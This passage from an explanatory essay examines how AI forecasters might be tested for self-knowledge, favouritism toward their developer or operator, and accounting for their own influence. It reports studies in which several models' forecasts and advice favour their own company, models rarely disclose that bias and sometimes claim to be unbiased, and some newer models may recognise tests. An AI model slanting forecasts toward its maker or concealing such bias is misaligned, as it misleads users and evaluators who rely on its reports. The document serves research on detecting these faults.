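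This bias could also affect forecasts. If someone asks a system whether its forecast will discourage a campaign's donors, it might reply that it only reports probabilities and treat the effect as zero. The evaluations didn't include such questions, so this is a guess.

### Training a model to predict itself

Developers might try to fix weak self-knowledge by training, as Binder and colleagues did. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own answers to yes-or-no questions about attitudes and conduct. Each model had to predict how much more often it would endorse a behaviour when doing so meant answering Yes rather than No. The predictions improved greatly on 40 categories of question that were not in the training data. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation between predictions and actual behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

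But the training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. Llama's tendency to favour Yes moved by 27 percentage points on average, and Gemma-4-31B's by 5. The training examples describe the model before training, so a model that learns them perfectly may still mispredict its behaviour afterwards. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour but only 0.85 with its new behaviour. Llama's predictions, however, fitted its new behaviour better than its old, even though its behaviour had changed the most.

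This is a small performative loop, in which training a model on descriptions of its own behaviour changes that behaviour. A fixed point would be a model whose behaviour still matches its training examples after it has learned them. A developer could look for one by repeatedly measuring the trained model and retraining the original on the new measurements until the behaviour stops changing. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of this process, and Gemma nearly reached a fixed point because its behaviour hardly changed.

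Training can also improve a model's score by making the model easier to predict. On the discrimination evaluation, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22. The correlation between the other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, although that average contains no information about Llama. Llama had become more like the other models, so about 0.09 of the gain reflects better self-knowledge. The remaining 0.13 is what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, a reduction in error that comes from changing the outcome.

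The gains were also narrow. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, Llama's accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reports on the wider evaluations rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Predicting the next word of an answer is apparently a different skill from describing how the model tends to behave.

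### The case that models have some introspective ability

Other research from 2026 is more favourable to introspection, but the tasks differ so much that the results don't directly contradict Blandfort and Pawar's.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether a model notices a change to its internal activity. He first recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in the model. He then told the model that researchers might inject such "thoughts", added the pattern in some trials but not in others, and asked whether the model noticed one. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

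*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model could pass this test by noticing that something is odd, without recognising that anyone has altered its activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey tested, which may do better. Even for a model that does well, noticing an injected concept is a very different task from predicting the forecast it will make next week.

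Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, came closer to measuring prediction. They gave models four tasks:

- predict a particular word of their next answer
- predict, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning
- identify which of five versions of a question had produced one of their answers
- write clues from which a fresh copy of the same model could guess a secret word.

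On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models were not near-copies, so Song and colleagues' objection applies, especially to the clues, because two copies of a model would have the same associations even if neither knew anything about itself.

The dilemma task is the most relevant to forecasting, since a forecaster may need to predict where a long process of research will lead. When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose after careful consideration, its prediction was closer to that eventual choice than its immediate answer to the dilemma was. But Naphade and colleagues suggest that asking a model for a prediction leads it to consider the dilemma more broadly. That could improve the prediction even if the model has no self-knowledge.

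The best evidence that a model has knowledge specific to itself comes from its explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. For instance, a rise from 70% to 79% is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger.

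Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions. Still, a forecaster's stated reasons seem to contain some information about how its forecast would change if the facts were slightly different.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one example, renaming two variables in a piece of code reduced how often Gemma-3-27B misdescribed it from 26 of 30 attempts to 1 of 30. The training helped models predict the effects of edits they hadn't seen before. But when the researchers trained two small models on each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

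A tester might ask a forecaster whether its answer would change if the prompt mentioned that a million people would read the forecast. Karvonen and colleagues' evidence suggests that an outsider with the right training could answer about as well. The tester can also run the prompt with and without that detail and compare the forecasts, which takes little effort and doesn't rely on self-knowledge.

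### Predicting the results of AI research

To allow for the effect of AI in general, a forecaster needs to know what AI research will achieve, which is different from knowing about itself. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested a small part of this knowledge. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs that solve eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Half were meant to improve the program's score, and half were plausible ideas that the model expected to lower it. The same models then made the changes.

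Five models saw the program, its current score and the proposed change, then predicted the new score. Bansal and colleagues analysed 269 of the ideas, leaving out failed runs and missing predictions. They divided each change in score by the typical spread of score changes on its task to make results comparable across tasks.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas. Its R², the share of variation its predictions and the results have in common, was 0.49. Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to its predictions as a function of the results, and the slope was 0.61. When a score improved by 2 units, Opus 5.5 had therefore predicted about 1.2 on average. All five models had slopes below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes.

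If this held more widely, AI forecasters would tend to underestimate AI's largest effects, including those of systems like themselves. That would be consistent with the 5% chance that top forecasters gave to AI solving a Millennium Problem within the year. But the slope is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope below 1, equal to R². Part of every result is luck, which no forecaster can predict, and the largest changes tend to be those where luck and the idea's effect were in the same direction.

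The reverse regression estimates the size of the results from the predictions. Its slope is R² divided by the first slope, and it should be 1 for a calibrated forecaster.

| Model | R² | Change in prediction per unit of result | Change in result per unit of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
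| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

On this measure, all five models' predictions were exaggerated. For each extra unit of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicted, the score improved by only about 0.8 units. The same forecaster's predictions can be too low for famous breakthroughs, even though people who act on its bold predictions will often be disappointed.

There are other reasons not to apply the result to forecasts of AI progress. The tasks were small, and Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. The models underestimated large failures as well as large successes, so their errors don't amount to pessimism about research. Progress also depends on how many ideas researchers try and which ones they keep, and predictions about single ideas don't capture this. Bansal and colleagues also cite research in which language models overestimated effects in social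 science experiments, so the direction of the error may depend on the subject.

The models didn't favour their own ideas when the prompt didn't identify who had written them. After allowing for its general optimism, a model was on average only 0.01 units more optimistic about its own ideas than the other models were (95% confidence interval −0.06 to +0.08). This rules out more than a small preference for familiar-looking ideas, but models might still favour work identified as their own or their developer's.

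### How much self-knowledge a forecaster needs

A forecaster can often allow for its influence with only a rough idea of its own behaviour. If readers respond with feedback strength b, and the forecaster misjudges the number they will see by e, its forecast of the event will be wrong by b × e. For the bill with the response function f(p) = 0.20 + 0.50p, misjudging the published number by 10 points makes the forecast wrong by 5 points. With a feedback strength of 0.02, the same mistake makes it wrong by only 0.2 points.

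General knowledge of AI forecasters may be enough to get that close. Suppose the bill's supporters respond to the average of ten AI forecasts. If all ten systems allow for readers' reactions, and each expects the others to do so, they can all forecast 40% and be correct. If the other nine ignore their influence and forecast 20%, the correct forecast for the tenth is the solution to p = 0.20 + 0.50 × (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1p), which is about 30.5%. To choose between 40% and 30.5%, the tenth system needs knowledge of how AI forecasters usually behave, but no special knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the knowledge models have is of this general kind, though it is far from perfect.

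General information about AI systems won't be enough when the system or its operator is unusual. A forecaster whose operator trades far more money than its rivals needs that information. An AI agent that has to predict whether it will finish a software project by Friday needs data on its own speed, which may be very different from the average. In both cases, the operator can put the facts in the prompt. Since models use their own records no better than outsiders do, the operator could also give the agent's record to another model and have it make the forecast.

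Weak self-knowledge therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster leaves its own influence out of its predictions. How the operator words the question may matter more. A system might predict no effect when asked about its own forecast but give a sensible estimate when asked how people respond to AI forecasts in general, so a tester should ask both questions.

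## Testing how forecasts treat the developer and the operator

Wording can also affect a forecast about the company behind the forecaster. Suppose an operator has a 60% chance of launching a product by June, and a careful outsider could work this out from its past launches and job adverts. If someone asks the operator's own forecaster about the launch, it could go wrong in three ways:

- It could ignore what the operator is doing, treat the product like any other start-up's, and answer 40%. This is omission.
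- It could take the operator's plans into account but answer 75% because a launch would be good for the operator. This is favouritism.
- It could notice that it has a conflict of interest and not tell the reader. This is non-disclosure, and it can happen even when the forecast is correct.

The forecast alone doesn't show whether the forecaster made errors, because they can cancel out. If the correct probability is 60%, a forecaster that leaves out 20 points for the operator's plans and adds 20 points out of favouritism will still answer 60%. Researchers have tested models for favouritism and non-disclosure, but there seems to be no published study of forecasters predicting their own operators' decisions.

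### Forecasts that shouldn't depend on a company's name

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested for favouritism with two forecasting tasks. In the first, AI Bubble, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks for the chance that the "AI bubble" will pop within five years. The investment only makes sense if the bubble doesn't pop soon. The named company is Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI, and the forecast should be the same for all of them.

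In the second task, AGI Tweet, the user quotes a post in which Gary Marcus argues that language models are not the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The user asks how likely language models are to lead to AGI within about a decade. Some versions of the post tag one of the six companies, but the question is about AGI from any company, so the tag shouldn't matter either.

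Each task had three wordings, and each wording had seven versions, six naming a different company each and one naming no company. Betley and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from each model for every combination of wording and version, or 21,000 per model for each task. The table shows by how many percentage points the average forecast changed when the prompt named the model's own company instead of one of the other five. The brackets give the range across the three wordings.

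| Model | AI Bubble (a minus favours the model's company) | AGI Tweet (a plus favours the model's company) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 (−4.9 to −1.1) | +2.8 (+1.3 to +4.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 (−8.1 to −5.0) | +3.2 (+1.4 to +6.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 (−3.7 to −0.1) | +0.8 (−0.3 to +2.4) |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.1 (−0.7 to +1.0) | −0.2 (−1.2 to +1.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 (−0.7 to +0.6) | −0.3 (−1.0 to +0.3) |
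| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 (+0.5 to +1.7) | −3.9 (−9.7 to +0.4) |

The Claude models' forecasts favoured Anthropic, the GPT models' were neutral on average, and Gemini's were slightly unfavourable to Google. Most of Gemini's result on AGI Tweet came from one of the three wordings.

Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They developed the tasks by trying them on Claude models and chose them partly because those models showed an effect. Tasks developed on GPT might have made GPT look worse. A model may also show no bias because it has no preference for its developer, rather than because it keeps its preferences out of its forecasts.

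They suggest training may explain some of the difference. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution" that discusses the company's mission and Claude's importance to its commercial success, but also tells Claude not to favor Anthropic's interests. OpenAI's equivalent document rules out treating the company's revenue as a goal in itself. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments didn't test it.

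The effects on forecasting accuracy are small. Even a 6.5-point bias adds only about 0.004 to the expected Brier score of an otherwise correct forecast. The bias matters more to an investor who asks several Claude-based systems for advice, because it will be in the same direction each time.

### Whether the gap is really favouritism

With 1,000 answers per version, random variation between answers hardly affects the averages, but three wordings are very few. A commenter in the AI Alignment Forum discussion of *Value leakage* reanalysed the data for Opus 4.8 and found that the gap between the model's forecasts for Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold across the wordings. If the three wordings are treated as a sample of the many ways to ask the question, the gap is not statistically significant (t = −2.29, where significance requires an absolute value above 4.30).

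When the same calculation is applied to the table's comparison of Anthropic with the other five companies, only one of the six Claude results passes (Opus 4.7 on AI Bubble, t = −7.3). Still, 17 of the 18 combinations of Claude model, task and wording favour Anthropic, so the choice of wordings probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

The commenter's other, more serious objection is that Gemini also gave its lowest chance of a crash when the user planned to invest in Anthropic, although it has no stake in that company. Something about Anthropic, such as its reputation or finances, may therefore lower any model's forecast of a crash. Betley and colleagues reply that models sometimes treat AI Bubble as a question about the named company's prospects. This misreading appears often enough in Gemini's written reasoning to explain its whole gap between Google and other companies, but not often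 enough in Claude's to explain Claude's whole gap. AGI Tweet is also harder to misread this way, and two of the three Claude models clearly favoured Anthropic there too.

A fairer measure would subtract the change seen in models from unconnected developers. If naming Anthropic lowers Claude's forecast by 6 points and lowers those models' forecasts by 4, only the 2-point difference is evidence of favouritism.

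Finke and Casper (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Corporate Loyalty*, though not with forecasts. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and asked questions such as whether the story was a reason to boycott the company. Other models scored how favourable the answers were to the company. A company's models counted as biased towards it only if their answers about it were more favourable than those of its rivals' models, after adjusting for how favourable the models were to companies in general.

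On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The result for Anthropic makes favouritism a more plausible explanation of Claude's forecasts. The result for OpenAI suggests that a model can make neutral forecasts about its developer and still give partial advice. In each of the four families that showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

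### What the models disclose

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether it is biased, because a model that answers 45% might have done so whichever company the user named. Betley and colleagues therefore estimated the share of biased answers from the whole distribution:

share biased = (F_own − F_other) / (1 − F_other).

An answer counts as favourable if it is on the helpful side of the median answer for other companies. F_own is the share of favourable answers when the prompt names the model's own company, and F_other is the share when it names another. If F_other is 0.50 and F_own is 0.65, the share of biased answers is 0.15/0.50 = 30%. To avoid exaggerating concealment, the researchers assumed that the biased answers were the ones with the most candid reasoning.

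On AI Bubble, the Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but didn't say whether it had affected the forecast. On AGI Tweet, they almost never mentioned one. In both tasks, no model acknowledged an actual influence in its reasoning more than 3.2% of the time. The researchers could see only summaries of most models' reasoning, but they also examined Opus 4.8's full reasoning. On AI Bubble, Opus 4.8 claimed to be unbiased in 39% of the full reasoning texts and 25% of the summaries.

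In one of these answers, about an investment in Anthropic, Opus 4.8 reached "roughly 50%" in its reasoning and then moved to 45%. The median for other companies was 50%. The reply began by telling the user that Anthropic had made the model and that some scepticism was appropriate. This disclosure is better than none, but the user still doesn't know whether to add five points to the forecast or leave it unchanged.

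Betley and colleagues suggest that models may fail to disclose bias because they intend to be unbiased and cannot detect that they are failing. This would fit the evidence that models predict their own behaviour poorly. Alternatively, training may have penalised admissions of bias. In either case, a tester should measure disclosure separately from bias and not treat a disclaimer as a correction.

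### Telling a model that it is a different model

A tester can separate favouritism from an honest opinion of a company by keeping the company the same and changing the identity given to the model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) did this with word associations. A model received a list of positive and negative words and had to write one of two names, such as OpenAI or Google, after each word.

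When the researchers told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT, 98% of its pairings favoured OpenAI over Google. When they told it it was a competing model, only 10% did. In a similar test with model names, GPT-4o showed no preference when they used it through OpenAI's API without telling it which model it was. Many operators use models through APIs, so their forecasters may show favouritism only if the prompt identifies the developer.

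Models can favour a company they know only from the prompt. When Lehr and colleagues told models that they were Kingo, a fictional model from a fictional company called Ramp AI, the models preferred both names. A forecaster could therefore favour a small operator that never appeared in its training text, as long as the prompt names it.

The effects were much smaller when models had something substantial to judge. In one experiment, GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When it was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it gave 4.77 to a chatbot built on GPT and 4.61 to one built on Gemini. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. Across 24 such comparisons, including ratings of job candidates and security software, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20. Telling them to be neutral barely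 reduced this bias. The main experiments used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old.

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, found no such preference on average. Four models rated plans for defending computer networks on a six-point scale, first with anonymous labels and then with the labels switched, so that each model saw a rival's plan under its own name. Each model rated 27 plans. ChatGPT rated plans 0.33 points higher under its own name and Claude 0.11 points higher, while Gemini rated them 0.26 points lower and Grok 0.19 points lower, for an overall average change of zero.

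When Malacaria and Zhang labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal", its average rating rose by 1.68 points. Labels could therefore still sway the evaluators in this experiment, so the result isn't well explained by the possibility that detailed information about each plan and a precise definition of risk left less room for bias.

Sample size is a better explanation. If a model's ratings of the same plan typically vary by a point between the two conditions, 27 plans are enough to reliably detect only an average change of about 0.54 points or more. Many of the differences Lehr and colleagues found were under 0.25. The average of zero could also result from some models favouring their own name while others mark it down, as Gemini did with Google in the forecasting tasks. Finally, the prompt described the evaluators as cybersecurity experts without saying which model they were, and GPT-4o's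 preference depended on having that information.

A larger grading experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. They had one model write every answer, attached the names of four models at random, and asked coding agents to choose the best answer to each of 2,500 questions. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex chose the two about equally often. The visible names may matter, since Bansal and colleagues found no self-preference for unlabelled research ideas. Overall, favouritism seems real but usually small, and it seems to vary by model, task and prompt.

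### The operator-swap test

None of these experiments can detect omission, because none compares a forecast with what a company went on to do. A suitable test would use questions whose outcome the operator can decide, such as whether firm A will launch its app by 30 June. The question would stay the same, but one prompt would not identify the forecaster's operator, one would name firm A as the operator, and one would name a rival.

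If firm A decides without seeing the forecast, the correct answer doesn't depend on who runs the forecaster. The table shows some possible results for a large set of launches, 60% of which went ahead.

| Average forecast, operator not named | Firm A named as operator | Rival named as operator | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | None |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | Favouritism |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | Omission, or missing information |
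| 40% | 60% | 40% | Unclear |

If changing the operator's name changes the forecast, the forecaster is showing favouritism, because the name shouldn't matter. This test can miss omission because it only compares the forecaster's own forecasts with each other. A forecaster that always ignores firm A's plans makes the same 20-point error in all three versions, so the tester can find the error only by checking the forecasts against the actual launches.

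The last row of the table is ambiguous even with the results. Naming firm A may have led the forecaster to consider the firm's plans, or favouritism may have happened to cancel the omission. To find out which, the tester should include outcomes that the operator can cause but wouldn't want to publicise, such as cancelling a product or missing its own deadline. Favouritism would lower the forecast probabilities of these outcomes, while attention to the operator's plans would raise them when a cancellation or delay is likely.

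A forecaster can't allow for plans it has no way of knowing, so the tester also has to distinguish ignoring a plan from not knowing about it. In half of the prompts, the tester could include a relevant fact, such as that firm A has booked advertising for a June launch. If the forecast rises from 40% to 60% with this fact, the forecaster had lacked information. If it stays at 40% even though firms with such bookings usually launch on time, the forecaster is leaving out the operator's actions.

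Detecting a 20-point omission would take about 50 independent decisions, but detecting a 5-point one would take about 750. No small firm makes that many comparable decisions, so testers would have to combine results from many operators, each with its own forecaster. They can test for favouritism much sooner, because they can compare the three versions without waiting for outcomes.

Trading allows a cleaner test because the tester can decide the operator's action by tossing a coin. Suppose the forecaster must predict whether the price of a contract on a small prediction market will end the day above 42 cents. If the coin lands heads, firm A buys $3,500 of the contract that morning. In the prompt, the tester truthfully tells the forecaster whether firm A will buy. If the price ends above 42 cents in 60% of markets with a purchase and 40% of those without one, the forecast should be 20 points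 higher when the forecaster is told that firm A will buy. If it is only 5 points higher, the forecaster has left out three quarters of the operator's effect.

About 100 markets in each group would be enough to detect a 20-point effect on the price. The forecast can't influence the purchase, so this test measures only whether the forecaster allows for its operator's actions. Trades intended to move a price may break an exchange's rules, so a play-money market would be safer.

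A developer is harder to swap than an operator because a model may be able to identify its developer even if the prompt doesn't name it. The false identities that worked on GPT-4o may not work on newer models. In the news experiment, two Claude models sometimes treated a story as possibly made up to test them. For questions about developers, the tester should therefore also compare forecasters built on different companies' models, as Finke and Casper did.

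Hiding names is a common remedy for favouritism. Malacaria and Zhang recommend it, and in the grading experiment both coding agents became unbiased when instructed to load only the questions and answers. But a forecaster that isn't told which company a question is about can't use that company's record or plans, so hiding the name may remove favouritism but also useful evidence. It is better to name the company and describe its plans without mentioning that the company runs the forecaster. This doesn't work if the company will act on the forecast, because the forecaster then needs to be told that its forecast affects the decision.

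## Testing directly whether a forecast includes its own effect

A forecaster may know that people will act on its forecast and still leave their reaction out of it. No published study seems to have tested for this in a forecaster that people use. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) came closest. It tested whether language models predict a stock market better after reading a theory of how investors' beliefs change the market.

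### Old booms and busts

The theory comes from the investor George Soros, who calls it reflexivity. Investors' beliefs move prices, and prices affect the companies. For example, a rising share price makes it easier for a company to raise money, which can improve its earnings and seem to justify the higher price. This can continue for years before it reverses.

Park gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro monthly data on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from the dot-com bubble (1996–2001) and the financial crisis (2004–2009). To stop the models from remembering what happened, Park removed the dates and the index's name and rescaled the prices. The models saw 36 or 60 months of data and predicted whether the index would rise or fall in the next month.

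The test used four prompts, each adding to the one before. The first gave the prices and described seven stages of a boom and bust. The second added company earnings, the third added Soros's theory, and the fourth added an account of how the theory applies at each stage. The table shows how often the models predicted the right direction over the 144 months.

| Prompt | GPT-5, 36 months | GPT-5, 60 months | Claude, 36 months | Claude, 60 months | Gemini, 36 months | Gemini, 60 months |
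|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and stages | 54.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 56.2% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Earnings added | 54.2% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 52.8% | 55.6% | 57.6% |
| Theory added | 53.5% | 56.2% | 54.2% | 52.8% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Theory applied to each stage | 50.7% | 59.0% | 56.9% | 52.8% | 56.9% | 59.0% |

Park concludes that awareness of reflexivity can improve forecasts, but unevenly, and the evidence for any improvement is thin. Adding the whole theory to the prompt that included earnings raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average across the six columns. The largest gain, GPT-5's with 60 months of data, was nine more correct months out of 144. That gain would be statistically significant only if the forecasts for no more than 21 months changed between right and wrong (for example, 15 gained and 6 lost), and Park doesn't report how many did.

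Park also calculated the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, for an investor who followed the forecasts. Holding shares throughout scored 0.35, and only 5 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt and length of data did better. Claude's score with 36 months of data fell from 0.43 to 0.22 when Park added the theory. According to Park, the theory helped Claude identify that the market was overvalued but not when the fall would begin, so its forecasts turned pessimistic too early.

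Like any backtest, this experiment can't show whether the models allow for their own influence, because their forecasts couldn't affect the index. The prompts describe how "participants" affect the market but never suggest that the model is one of them. Park leaves that addition to future work, but it wouldn't help with the same historical data, because the correct forecasts would stay the same.

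### Markets made of forecasts

A proper test requires forecasts that help determine the outcome. Economists have long run laboratory markets that work this way with people, and some now run them with language models. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes had groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents predict a price for 50 rounds. Apart from a little random noise, the price depended only on the group's average forecast, m. In one market the price was 20/21 × (m + 3), so high forecasts raised it, as they can in a speculative boom. In the other it was 20/21 × (123 − m), so high forecasts lowered it, as when farmers expect a good price for a crop, plant more of it, and the larger harvest brings the price down.

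Both markets have a fixed point at 60. Prices approached it slowly in the first market. In the second, they approached it quickly, swinging above and below it. This doesn't show that the models considered their own influence, because agents that merely repeated the last price would also get close to 60. In the first market, if such agents started at 30, the price would be about 57 after 50 rounds.

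Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran a similar market with 15 models, most of them newer. They told the models that higher predictions would increase demand for the asset, but not how the price was calculated. Some models settled on the fixed point, which was again 60. Others produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Even the models that settled on 60 may not have considered the effect of their own forecasts. They knew that the asset paid an average of 3 per round and that the interest rate was 5%, so they could have calculated its textbook value, 3/0.05 = 60.

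In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 50 GPT-5 agents to predict how many of them would pay to join something that became more valuable as more agents joined. There was only one round, so the agents had no earlier prices to copy. They predicted too few participants when the price was low and too many when it was high. Their typical error was 6.7 participants when they gained little from each other's presence, and 14.0 when they gained three times as much.

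The agents therefore did worse when the outcome depended more on what they all expected. Caution could also explain some of this, since unsure forecasters tend to answer near the middle of the range. When the agents could see a long series of earlier rounds with steadily rising prices, the larger error fell to 5.2. Seeing past results helps, but one-off questions don't provide any, so a test of whether a forecaster includes its own effect should ask each question once, without showing the forecaster any results.

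### Five versions of one question

The following design combines published methods, but nobody seems to have run it as a whole. The tester asks the same question in five versions, each in a separate conversation. The table uses the example of the bill, with the response function f(p) = 0.20 + 0.50p.

| Version | What the bill's supporters will see | Correct forecast | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
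| Private | No forecast | 20% | The starting point for the other versions |
| Response stated | The system's forecast, with the response function given in the prompt | 40% | Whether the system can do the arithmetic |
| Response inferred | The system's forecast, with no response function given | 40% | Whether it includes its effect without being prompted |
| Rival | Another forecaster's number, 60% | 50% | Whether it treats its own forecast differently from other people's |
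| Copies | The average forecast of ten copies of the system | 40% | Whether it expects the copies to answer as it does |

In the version that states the response function, a system that answers 20% has ignored it, and one that answers 30% has corrected for it only once. If a system can't reach the correct answer of 40% even in this version, its failures in the other versions may come from arithmetic errors.

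In the "response inferred" version, the prompt describes who the supporters are and how they behaved during earlier campaigns, but doesn't mention that they might react to the forecast. A system that answers 40% when the prompt states the response and 20% here can do the calculation but doesn't do it unprompted. To know that 40% is correct, the tester needs either a field measurement of the response or an invented bill with enough background for a careful reader to estimate it. Otherwise, this version shows only whether the forecast moves in the right direction.

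If supporters will see a rival's forecast of 60%, the bill's chance of passing is 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 50%. A rival forecast of 40% would make a poor test, because the right answer would also be 40% and a system could get it by copying. Seeing the rival's number might also lead the system to raise its estimate of the bill's popularity. To measure this, the tester can add a version in which the system sees the 60% but the supporters don't.

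If a system answers 50% in the rival version but 20% when it must infer the response to its own forecast, it seems to overlook its own influence in particular. However, the rival version takes only one step of arithmetic, while in the other version the system's forecast changes the outcome it is predicting. A fairer comparison would show the supporters an earlier forecast of 60% from the system itself. The correct answer would still be 50%, and only the source of the 60% forecast would differ from the rival version.

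Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, made a similar comparison with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If every player reasons perfectly, they all pick 0, the fixed point. Kim told 28 models that they were playing against humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you".

For the 21 models that treated humans and AI differently, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models, whether or not these were described as "like you". Adding that description lowered a model's usual guess by only 1.15 on average. The models' opinion of AI in general explains nearly all of the difference between their guesses against humans and against AI, though Kim sees the results as evidence of self-awareness. Blandfort and Pawar similarly found that models' descriptions of themselves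 are mostly generic. Twelve of the models already guessed 0 against other AI models and could not go lower, so a forecasting test should use questions on which the answer can move either way.

**Copies.** As in the earlier example of ten AI forecasters, a copy that expects the other nine to forecast 20% should answer about 30.5%. But here the others have the same prompt and will probably reason the same way. If they do, all ten will answer about 30.5%, and the bill's chance will be about 35%. A forecast shared by all ten copies is correct only if it is 40%.

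Copies of a model answer alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that a market of 1,000 agents built on the same model contains about as much independent judgement as 1.4 forecasters. The agents answered factual questions, including some about popular misconceptions, so the figure may differ for future events.

Some models may not take this similarity into account. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They told each model how similar its decisions were to the other player's. At 100% similarity, six of the nine always cooperated. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and it tended to treat the other player's choice as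 separate from its own in its reasoning. A forecaster that reasoned this way might answer 30.5% in the copies version.

In forecasting, similarity to the copies is evidence about what number the supporters will see, even though philosophers disagree about whether it is a good reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Kundu and colleagues also found that three models cooperated at least some of the time when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Just mentioning the copies could change a forecast, so the tester should include a version in which the copies exist but nobody sees their forecasts.

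The copies could trade instead of giving advice. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which an asset's price rises when language-model agents buy more than they sell, and falls when they sell more than they buy. The agents knew the asset's true value, and the price followed it more closely as their share of the market grew. If the copies shared a mistaken estimate of the value, their trades would push the price towards that estimate, and a correct forecast of the price would have to include this effect.

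### The share of own effect included

The tester can summarise the result as the share of its own effect that a forecaster includes:

share = (published forecast − private forecast) / (fixed point − private forecast).

Suppose a system forecasts 0.20 for the bill in private and 0.28 when the supporters will see its forecast. The fixed point is 0.40, so the forecast has moved 0.08 of the 0.20 needed to reach it, a share of 0.4. A forecaster that ignores its influence scores 0, and one that fully allows for it scores 1. The fixed point should be calculated from the system's own private forecast, so that this score doesn't also penalise the system for misjudging the bill's chances.

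If the response function is linear, the share also equals the fraction of the omission error that the forecaster removes. Announcing 0.28 gives the bill a chance of 0.34, an error of 0.06. Ignoring the reaction altogether would leave an error of 0.10, so the system has removed 40% of that error.

A forecaster that corrects only once announces 0.30, and its share is 0.5. In general, one round of correction gives a share of 1 − b, where b is the feedback strength, and n rounds give 1 − bⁿ. When b is 0.10, a single correction gives a share of 0.9, which is good enough for most purposes. In the measles example, where b is −0.50, a single correction lowers the forecast from 0.60 to 0.30, past the fixed point at 0.40, and the share is 1.5. The tester should use questions with several feedback strengths to distinguish a forecaster that always corrects once, whose share will change with b, from one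 that always makes 40% of the right adjustment, whose share will stay at 0.4.

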